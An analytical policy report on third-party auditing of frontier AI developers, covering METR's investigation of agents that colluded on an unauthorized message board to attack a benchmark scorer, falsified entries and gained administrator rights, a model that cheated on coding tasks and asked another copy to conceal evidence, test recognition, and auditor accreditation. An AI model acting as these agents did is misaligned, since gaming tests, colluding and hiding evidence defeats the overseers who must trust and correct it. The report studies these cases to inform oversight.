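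OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including raw reasoning traces, and the records of an unauthorized message board that the agents had used. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also had free use of an OpenAI model to help with the analysis, and OpenAI switched off its cybersecurity filters because they were interfering with the work.

With this, METR could establish several things that nobody could have learned by testing a finished model:

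- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.
- Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small tests.

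The findings about motive depended on the reasoning traces. A log of actions alone would have shown the break-in but not what the agents hoped to gain from it.

The choice of data mattered as much as the amount. At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample overrepresents the agents that attacked and can leave out others that helped organize them. After METR noted that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler rule designed to catch every agent that had used the main message board. The team then revised its report substantially. For example, it had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on its last visit that it was an agent's name.

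The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

METR also could not put the main model involved in a similar situation to see whether it would behave the same way, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them directly, and it had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the records, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records but could not rule it out.

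The agreed scope also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May. METR did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat. A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had proposed that investigators ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

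The public has a fairly good account of what the agents did in one week of July, but METR's report can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. An auditor checking compliance with a safety framework would need to know about the safeguards and fixes more than about the agents' conversations.

### What the embedded evaluators are meant to add

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, partly in response to incidents like this one. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also sabotage its successor while still in internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and tests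 of the model alone cannot reveal these.

METR's access had been growing before the pledges. To review Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public could not read. For another review, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results of its internal monitoring and the questions from a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment that allowed more direct access to private information than earlier ones had, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

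Reviewers who work from documents the company sends them can miss evidence they don't know exists. An evaluator embedded in the company could hear about a failed test over lunch and ask to see the results. That advantage depends on freedom to move around and talk to people, so the limits on contact with staff in OpenAI's pilots matter a lot.

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached agreements with their first evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it is also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves, Tom's Guide reports. Apollo Research will take up some of the questions that METR could not pursue in August. Its team at OpenAI will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, whether tests can bring this behavior out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

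As thezvi noticed, OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a company could honor it without giving anyone that access.

### Why access is not evidence

Even complete access would not guarantee a useful audit, an objection Brookings raises in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The article considers how to make the results of the September pledges useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

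Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An evaluator could sit beside the monitoring team for a week, watch the system work and learn nothing about agents that the system doesn't cover. To test the claim, the evaluator needs a list of agents from another source, such as records of computing use, and should check a random sample of them against the monitoring logs. If all of 300 randomly chosen agents appear in the logs, the share that escapes monitoring is probably below 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), but the same result shows very little if the company chooses the 300.

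Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Auditors may run out of resources before they reach the limits of their access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. He added that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in arguing that companies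 need more scrutiny, but METR's August investigation supports his view.

The team in that investigation had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. A transcript of four million tokens is roughly three million words, which would take a person about 200 hours to read. The team had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. METR reports that these agents made errors and poor judgments that the team did not catch for some time, and expects that others remain.

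An Illinois auditor could face the same problem with a year of a developer's records. Until the field settles its auditing standards, an audit might satisfy the Act even if the developer opened all its files to a team too small to read them.

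## Whether evaluation science can support a legal duty

Even a large team with full access must rely on tests, and many people who design tests of AI models say the tests aren't good enough to carry legal weight. Supporters of the Illinois audits, such as the NYU Stern center, reply that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a poor test undermines an adequacy assessment far more than a compliance audit.

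### The case that the science is not ready

Apollo Research, which tests models itself, made an early version of the argument. Its paper *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) called evaluation "much more an art than a science". A company that stood to lose a lot of money by holding back a model might fight the decision in court, and Apollo didn't think current evaluations could withstand that scrutiny.

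Apollo used aviation to show how a technical field matures. In the early 1900s, pioneers were mainly trying to make planes fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry began to agree on basic standards. Aviation was "ready for law" in Apollo's sense only after about 1960, when it had settled techniques, safety statistics and clear consequences for each result. Apollo thought testing for dangerous abilities was still at a very early stage.

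The aviation example partly undercuts the conclusion. Apollo's timeline includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft more than 30 years before the field counted as mature. Apollo claimed only that a half-mature field cannot support comprehensive laws, so a narrow legal duty could still make sense.

Evaluators still expressed similar doubts in 2026. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects results to vary more as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to many agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. In the same report, Alex Mallen warned that people can infer little from results outside the settings of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment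 in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

In a post on Redwood Research's blog, the author was unsure whether current techniques alone could, about a year later, reliably catch a misaligned frontier model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. The author was less concerned about 2026 models, which seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests showed. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028.

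*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, gives the harshest judgment. It treats weak tests as a problem of scientific quality when academics use them to compare models, but as "a governance failure" when they are used for safety certification or regulatory claims. It argues that evaluators present their results as more valid and precise than they are, though it does not call current evaluations worthless.

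Most of these critics want better tests. Apollo, for example, asked governments and large AI companies to fund the research. The trade group NetChoice, by contrast, cited the lack of recognized standards as a reason to oppose the Illinois mandate.

### How a test can mislead

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designer wants to measure. Suppose a law restricted any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Nobody could safely test for that ability in full, so a tester might give the model a written exam in virology. A score of 95% would show extensive knowledge of virology, but novices may fail mainly because of poor laboratory technique, which the exam doesn't cover. The score would then overstate the danger. A low score could understate the danger if the model was good at explaining, from a photograph, why an experiment had failed.

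Standard benchmarks can leave out abilities that are central to the risk of losing control of AI. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. However, the evaluators METR and Apollo have designed their own tests in some of these areas.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by improving the instructions or giving it more time to reason. Small choices can change the results greatly. Apollo cites a study in which subtle changes to a prompt's format moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo also describes how Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a widely used exam in late 2023 after Google combined the model's answers in a new way. GPT-4 still won under an older method, and days later Microsoft regained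 the record for GPT-4 with another prompting technique.

When a tester reports that a model cannot do something, the finding means that this tester could not get the model to do it in the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Auditors could take longer over an annual audit, which doesn't have to fit a launch date, but customers may already have been using the model for months.

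Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they adjust their prompts until it does well on 100 questions and then report its score on those same questions. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper recommends developing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

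Even a valid, well-run test may not predict what happens in real use. Ho, Martin and Tagal write in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance. For example, a tester might give an AI agent five tools and a tidy set of files, while a customer connects it to 50 tools and ten years of disorganized records.

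Prediction is even harder when models recognize tests. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced their pollution, then emitted about 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Checking whether a model mentions being tested helps only a little, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

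The Volkswagen case also offers some support for legal duties. The official test failed, but the law limited pollution on the road as well as in the laboratory, so authorities had a clear basis for investigations and recalls once road measurements exposed the difference. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare test results with logs of how people used the model.

### What 3,000 clean runs would prove

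Suppose a tester runs an AI agent 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at about 3 divided by the number of runs.

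A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures over a million uses. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. A company might accept 1,000 badly formatted spreadsheets, but it would be terrible if an agent broke into other companies' computers 1,000 times.

More runs would help, but the number needed grows quickly. Apollo hoped that a mature field could guarantee that the chance of a bad outcome was below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean runs. To show that a million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, a tester would need about 3 million clean runs. At a hypothetical $10 for each long task, those 3 million runs would cost $30 million, about 30 times the price of a basic AAL-2 audit.

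These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester ran 100 different tasks 30 times each. If the agent's behavior depends mostly on the task, the repetitions add little information, and the test is closer to 100 independent runs than 3,000. The upper bound then rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

Even 3,000 independent runs support the 0.1% figure only for situations like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of real uses involve a kind of task the tester never tried, and the agent fails on 20% of those. Over a million uses, that makes 2,000 failures, twice the maximum implied by the 0.1% figure, even though the tester calculated that figure correctly.

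A failure rate is a poor measure of deliberate misuse because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A safeguard might fail on one random prompt in a million and still fail every time for someone who has found a way around it, and that person can share the method with others.

### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could write software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tests a model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. From the results, METR estimates what it calls the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

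GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests for grading its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each scoring such attempts differently.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours. No current law does this, but a legislature might want a measurable threshold of this kind.

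| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the law require extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for a different skill, although the ability to find flaws in a computer system may also be relevant to a safety law. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, although that choice seems neutral. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

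The 24-hour limit lies inside both of the intervals METR published, so even if everyone agreed to count cheating as failure, METR could not say with confidence whether the model was above or below the limit. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR's standard rule would also create an odd incentive if a law adopted it. The more a model cheated, the lower its measured time horizon would be, so a company could stay under the limit with a model that broke more rules. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever wrote the instructions could also shift the result. The problem may be hard to remove. In a November 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Mallen and two co-authors argue that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because cheating raises their score.

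A legislature could settle the scoring rule in advance, but it would also have to decide what happens when the confidence interval includes the limit. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck describes a similar choice for an assessor who gets too little evidence from a company, between assuming the worst and making a best guess. Assuming the worst gives the company a reason to provide more evidence, but it can make the assessor look uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind reportedly found the ratings less credible as a result. A best guess is more believable but rewards a company for withholding unfavorable evidence.

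METR relied on other evidence, including additional test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment may well be right, and courts often weigh expert opinions of this kind. But an opinion based partly on the company's own figures is weaker support for a penalty than a reliable measurement would be.

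Some of METR's other evidence would be even harder to turn into a pass mark. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore be evidence of either safety or concealment, and METR doubts that a traditional test before release could distinguish the two.

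### What a compliance audit needs instead

A compliance auditor can often reach a sound conclusion without knowing the model's true ability. Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every release, staff will measure the model's time horizon, count cheating as failure, show the result to a safety committee, and add safeguards if it reaches 24 hours. The auditor checks the dates on the test logs, recalculates the score under the promised rule, reads the committee's minutes, and asks staff what happened. If the score was 11.3 hours and the committee saw it before the release, the company kept its promises.

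An adequacy assessor has to answer harder questions about the same release: whether cheating should count as failure, whether 24 hours is the right limit, whether a coding test is enough to judge danger, and whether the safeguards would work. The assessor needs to know how dangerous the model is, and the measurement problems make that hard to determine.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which verify a company's records against a standard. The comparison fits compliance audits fairly well, because an accountant can confirm that a company reported its debts correctly without predicting whether it will go bankrupt.

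Statistics are also more useful in a compliance audit. The rule of three is valid when an auditor samples at random from a complete list, such as a company's access permissions, but no one can draw a random sample of everything people will ask a model to do next year.

Adequacy assessors must also choose whether to judge how well a company handles current risks or how ready it is for future ones, a choice compliance auditors can mostly avoid. Buck, who draws this distinction, thinks current risks will probably remain minor until shortly before they become severe, so an assessor who looks only at the present could give good marks until it was nearly too late. But judging readiness requires contentious assumptions about how AI will develop.

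### How well the argument fits the laws

The distinction between compliance and adequacy answers much of the objection in Illinois, where the Act sets no pass mark for a model.

Auditors sometimes have to judge evidence about what a model can do. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers claims about a model's abilities, so if a company says its model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons, the auditor has to form a view on whether the evidence supports that. A vague framework causes a similar problem. If a company promises to add safeguards when a model offers "significant help" to a novice, the auditor would have to judge whether the company was right to decide that the model hadn't reached that point. A promise that specifies a test, a scoring rule and a limit would be much easier to audit, though the test could still be a bad one.

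The adequacy assessment in the FRONTIER Act would require far more from evaluation science, because the assessor has to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the model's benefits are worth $500 million a year. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $1 billion a year and it fails. No current test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities for a catastrophe that has never happened.

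The bill has a safeguard against starting too early, because an honest official could delay the adequacy duty by refusing to license any assessor whose methods fell short. But the official might find it hard to keep refusing after Congress had told the public that independent assessments were coming.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice have accepted an especially demanding standard. Their model evaluations must show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the measurement network notes in its guidance. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, which Mallen says is difficult to establish. The European Commission will probably have to accept imperfect evidence of it or find that many evaluations fall short.

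Elsewhere, lawmakers have endorsed evaluation more often than they have enforced it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it studied. Only two of them, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law, bind model developers. In most cases the developer evaluated its own model. So no country has much experience of companies disputing an outsider's test results in court.

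### Whether a legal duty would improve the science

Supporters of mandates argue that evaluation will mature faster if companies have to pay for it. The European think tank interface expects the EU's code to encourage a market for AI assurance, and wants governments to support that market with grants and competitions and to expand their own testing institutes. Ho and his co-authors argue that governance should rest on "legally grounded, ongoing evaluation" instead of occasional technical tests, though they consider current practice strikingly thin.

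Existing mandates have been less encouraging, since New York's auditors kept using incomplete data and Europe's platforms defined many of their own benchmarks. A legal duty creates work for auditors, but whether they use that work to develop better methods depends on what else the law requires.

Publishing methods in enough detail for others to repeat them would help most. The measurement network advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and report uncertainty along with the score. It also considers it good practice to preregister a study by settling its objectives and methods before collecting data. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods, but the audited company may redact the details.

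Mandated audits could also show which tests predict incidents. Illinois will collect both audit reports and reports of serious incidents, so researchers could check whether companies with poor audits later had more incidents. For Apollo, one mark of a mature field is knowing how well results on current systems predict the behavior of future ones. But progress would be slow. Six developers audited once a year would produce only 30 audits in five years, and there might be too few serious incidents to reveal a pattern. Minor incidents and near misses are more common, so they would be more informative.

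The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded Apollo's call for a science of evaluations but warned against reinventing methods that already exist in other fields. Psychologists, for example, have long studied whether a test measures what it should, and medical researchers have decades of experience with preregistration. AI evaluators could adopt these practices without waiting for a law.

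### Disclosure first and audits later

Another option is to make companies publish their frameworks, test results and incidents now, and require audits once researchers have agreed on standards. The 2025 drafts of California's SB 53 took this approach most clearly, putting off the first audits until 2030. Matt Schruers, who represents a technology trade group, takes a related position, asking lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one.

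Among independent groups, CDT (2025) supports part of the reasoning. It praised a draft of the California report for its focus on "evidence-seeking policy", which reveals information that regulators and the public need to manage AI risks. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't imply that audits should wait. CDT has since published advice on designing outside assessments.

Waiting to require audits has advantages. A legislature that writes a bad test into law may struggle to remove it, especially after auditors have built a business around it. Companies' published frameworks would show which promises they share, and those could become the first audit standards. In the meantime, no developer would receive a pass from a weak audit.

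Disclosure doesn't solve the measurement problem, though. A published test score can mislead in all the same ways as an audited one, and outsiders are less likely to find out. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall", and companies often give few details of how they reached the results in their system cards. An auditor could at least check whether the company had run several versions of a test and published only the best result.

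A plan to impose the duty later also needs a date or a condition for when it begins. California's 2030 audit requirement was removed from the bill before it passed, and the enacted law has no provision for restoring it. A legislature could instead set a scientific condition, such as requiring adequacy assessments once two independent teams had tested several models and reached the same conclusion each time. Governor Newsom's expert group, which was due to advise in November 2026 on standards for an adequate audit, could have proposed such a condition. Politicians may not want to wait for one to be met, because roughly three out of four Californians in a Carnegie Endowment survey said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

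Compliance audits don't need to wait for the same condition. Most large developers have already published frameworks, so auditors can begin preparing now.

### What current methods can support

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests where evaluators agree. The network includes government institutes from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. Its members agreed on good practice for automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of another model. The guidance covers existing tests of ability but not how to interpret the results.

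It also leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk:

- tests of AI agents, which an auditor would need to judge the risk of a cyberattack without human oversight;
- expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people, which bear on weapons;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, which bear on whether it would try to escape human control;
- attacks on safeguards, which show whether a company's protections work.

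Some methods do exist, and the guidance refers readers to other publications on several of these subjects. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the network will focus particularly on agents next. But governments do not yet agree on these tests to the same extent. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research subjects.

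Imperfect tests can still produce important findings. Stosz considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about how safe its models are. Mallen, despite his doubts, believes there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. He called that "really good news".

Testing a model is better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling it out. A law could therefore attach firm consequences to a demonstrated danger while giving much less weight to a test that finds none.

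| Question for the auditor | Main evidence | What current methods can support |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Dated logs, minutes and interviews | A firm answer, if the records are complete |
| Did it control access to its systems as promised? | A random sample from a complete list | An error rate with a known margin |
| How did the model score on a named test? | A second run under the same rules | A fairly repeatable score on simple automated tests; a less stable one for agents |
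| Can the model do a particular dangerous thing? | Expert testing with the safeguards off | Strong evidence if it can; weak evidence if testers fail to bring the ability out |
| Do the safeguards stop attackers? | Attempts to defeat them | One success disproves the company's claim; many failures support it only in part |
| Will the model behave as intended in real use? | Tests compared with logs of actual use | A partial answer that a new version may overturn |
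| Is catastrophic risk acceptably low? | All of the above, plus an estimate of benefits | Expert judgment, with no agreed way to measure the risk |

An adequacy assessor could make that last judgment easier to check by saying in advance what would change it. According to UK AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation similarly recommends that testers with limited resources first decide whose decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an assessor who followed this advice would have had to choose a scoring rule before seeing that the choice changed the result from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

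## Who should accredit the auditors

When an audit's conclusion rests on expert judgment, somebody has to decide who is qualified to make it. In Illinois the developer mostly decides, because no state body approves auditors. The White House accord has the same gap, since it names no auditors and creates no certification process (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). Two developers could therefore both honor the accord with assessments of vastly different rigor, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but she is right about this.

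Clients can't easily judge auditors themselves. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can read an auditor's impressive LinkedIn profile without learning whether the person has ever done such work. When asked what the field needs, he said he would build accreditation first.

### What an accreditor does

An accreditor judges auditors, not AI companies. It can be a government agency, an independent board or a private body. A complete system of accreditation involves five jobs:

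- admitting auditors, after checking their competence and independence;
- setting standards for what an audit must cover and how much evidence it needs;
- inspecting finished audits to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions;
- disciplining auditors who do poor work, for instance with fines or public criticism;
- removing those who don't improve.

Inspection is the least familiar of these jobs. Suppose an auditor checks 60 permissions to use the systems that store a model's weights and reports that the company had properly approved all of them. An inspector later asks where the list of permissions came from and learns that the company supplied it and left out every outside contractor. The company's controls may still be fine, but the auditor didn't have the evidence to say so, and without the inspection nobody outside the company would have known.

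Proposals for AI usually give more detail on admitting auditors than on inspecting them. California's new registry, for example, enrolls auditors and takes complaints about them. But people can only complain about a bad audit if they can tell it was bad, and few outsiders will be able to do that when a frontier developer's audit is confidential.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

The most developed design comes from Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint from December 2019. The later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023, updated for publication in 2026), starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical rules quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Governments usually respond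 by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit because the details often involve choices about values.

A 2021 report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers statistical measures of bias, but people disagree about which measure is fair. In other parts of the economy, judges, juries and regulators settle such disputes, and the public can ultimately hold them to account.

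Hadfield and Clark would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as how often a bank's systems approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses and show that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
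4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete by inventing better methods. One that oversees banks might build software that continually samples each bank's transactions, which they doubt a public agency would do. A private regulator could also hold licenses in many countries and adapt its service to each, sparing companies some duplicate inspections. Clark has a personal stake, since such regulators would oversee his company, Anthropic.

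Andrew Freedman's group, Fathom, promotes a similar design built on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed IVOs compete to verify them, and AI companies opt in. An IVO in this version has fewer powers than a private regulator, because it can refuse to certify a company but can't impose the smaller penalties that Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

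A company would opt in partly for protection in court. A speaker from Fathom described the offer as a "rebuttable presumption" that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. If an AI agent destroyed a hospital's records and the hospital sued the developer for negligence, the hospital would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. If an IVO had verified the developer, the court would start by presuming that it had been careful, and the hospital would have to overturn that presumption, perhaps with emails showing that the developer switched off a safeguard soon after the IVO's visit.

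How much a certificate protects a company in court depends on how easily a victim can overcome that protection. Connecticut's pilot, which legislators passed in the spring of 2026, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the model.

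The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers. Fathom (2026) praised it for holding companies and verifiers to one public standard while leaving testing methods open. The one major change Fathom requested was to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The best argument for this design is that it would give experts somewhere to work other than the AI companies. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone detecting it. A legal requirement for verification would bring steady income, which Freedman and Hadfield expect to attract engineers, security researchers and eventually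 insurers. They believe METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the major audit firms already have the talent.

The field is short of science as well as talent. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by Freedman or one of his colleagues, concedes that the field is nowhere near the science that serious oversight needs. A license can show that a verifier uses the best available tests, but those tests may still be poor.

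### What the verifiers would compete on

In July 2026, the independent policy analyst Keller Scholl criticized the IVO model in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an article in the online publication Transformer. He was responding to an earlier Transformer article by Freedman, who had argued that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl replies that vaccines have been drawn into politics even though they are safe, and he finds nothing in Freedman's proposal that would protect AI testing any better.

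His larger objection is economic. Suppose two licensed verifiers both meet the government's minimum. One takes six months and charges $3 million because it looks for dangers the minimum doesn't cover, while the other takes six weeks and charges $1 million. If both certificates give the same legal protection, a developer has little reason to hire the more thorough verifier. Scholl concludes that verifiers would do the minimum, since "anything else is bad business," and compete on speed and cost.

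Customers sometimes prevent this. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they will be inside if it burns. But Scholl thinks some AI buyers would be happy with a lightly regulated product, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The threat of losing a license might not keep verifiers honest either. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and that governments have avoided destroying another large accounting firm. In 2005, for instance, American prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. If a country had only three licensed verifiers of frontier AI, its officials would be just as reluctant to close one.

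The threat of losing a license is even weaker when disasters are rare. Suppose a license is worth $20 million in future profits, and a careless review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that makes the verifier lose its license. The expected cost of carelessness is then only $20,000, which would pay for very little testing. Hadfield and Clark's design works much better for fraudulent bank transactions, because there are enough of them for the government to see within months which regulators are good. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials to revoke a license without waiting for a catastrophe, but they would first have to discover that a verifier had approved inadequate safeguards.

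Neutral assignment would stop developers from picking the quickest verifier. Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to drive innovation, since verifiers would have little reason to spend money improving their methods if they all got the same share of the work regardless of quality.

This is a real difficulty for Fathom, but an accreditor could get around part of it by assigning audits by lot, with better odds for verifiers whose work holds up when a second team repeats it. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the accreditor instead of the developer. The Gujarat experiment did something similar when it paid auditors more for accurate readings. The lottery, like that experiment's repeat measurements, would suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments.

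Freedman and Hadfield published their article a month after Scholl's but did not address his argument about speed and cost. Fathom concedes an important part of that argument. It wants verification to be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and it accepts that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both address catastrophic risk, so the case for competition is weakest for the audits they would require.

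Fathom also compares two proposals for what the government should standardize. OpenAI's would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set only the audit method and let each developer hire its own auditor. Anthropic's would have CAISI set the safety outcome. Fathom prefers Anthropic's approach because it defines what "safe enough" means. That approach also gives verifiers less room to compete by being lenient, as long as somebody can measure the outcome.

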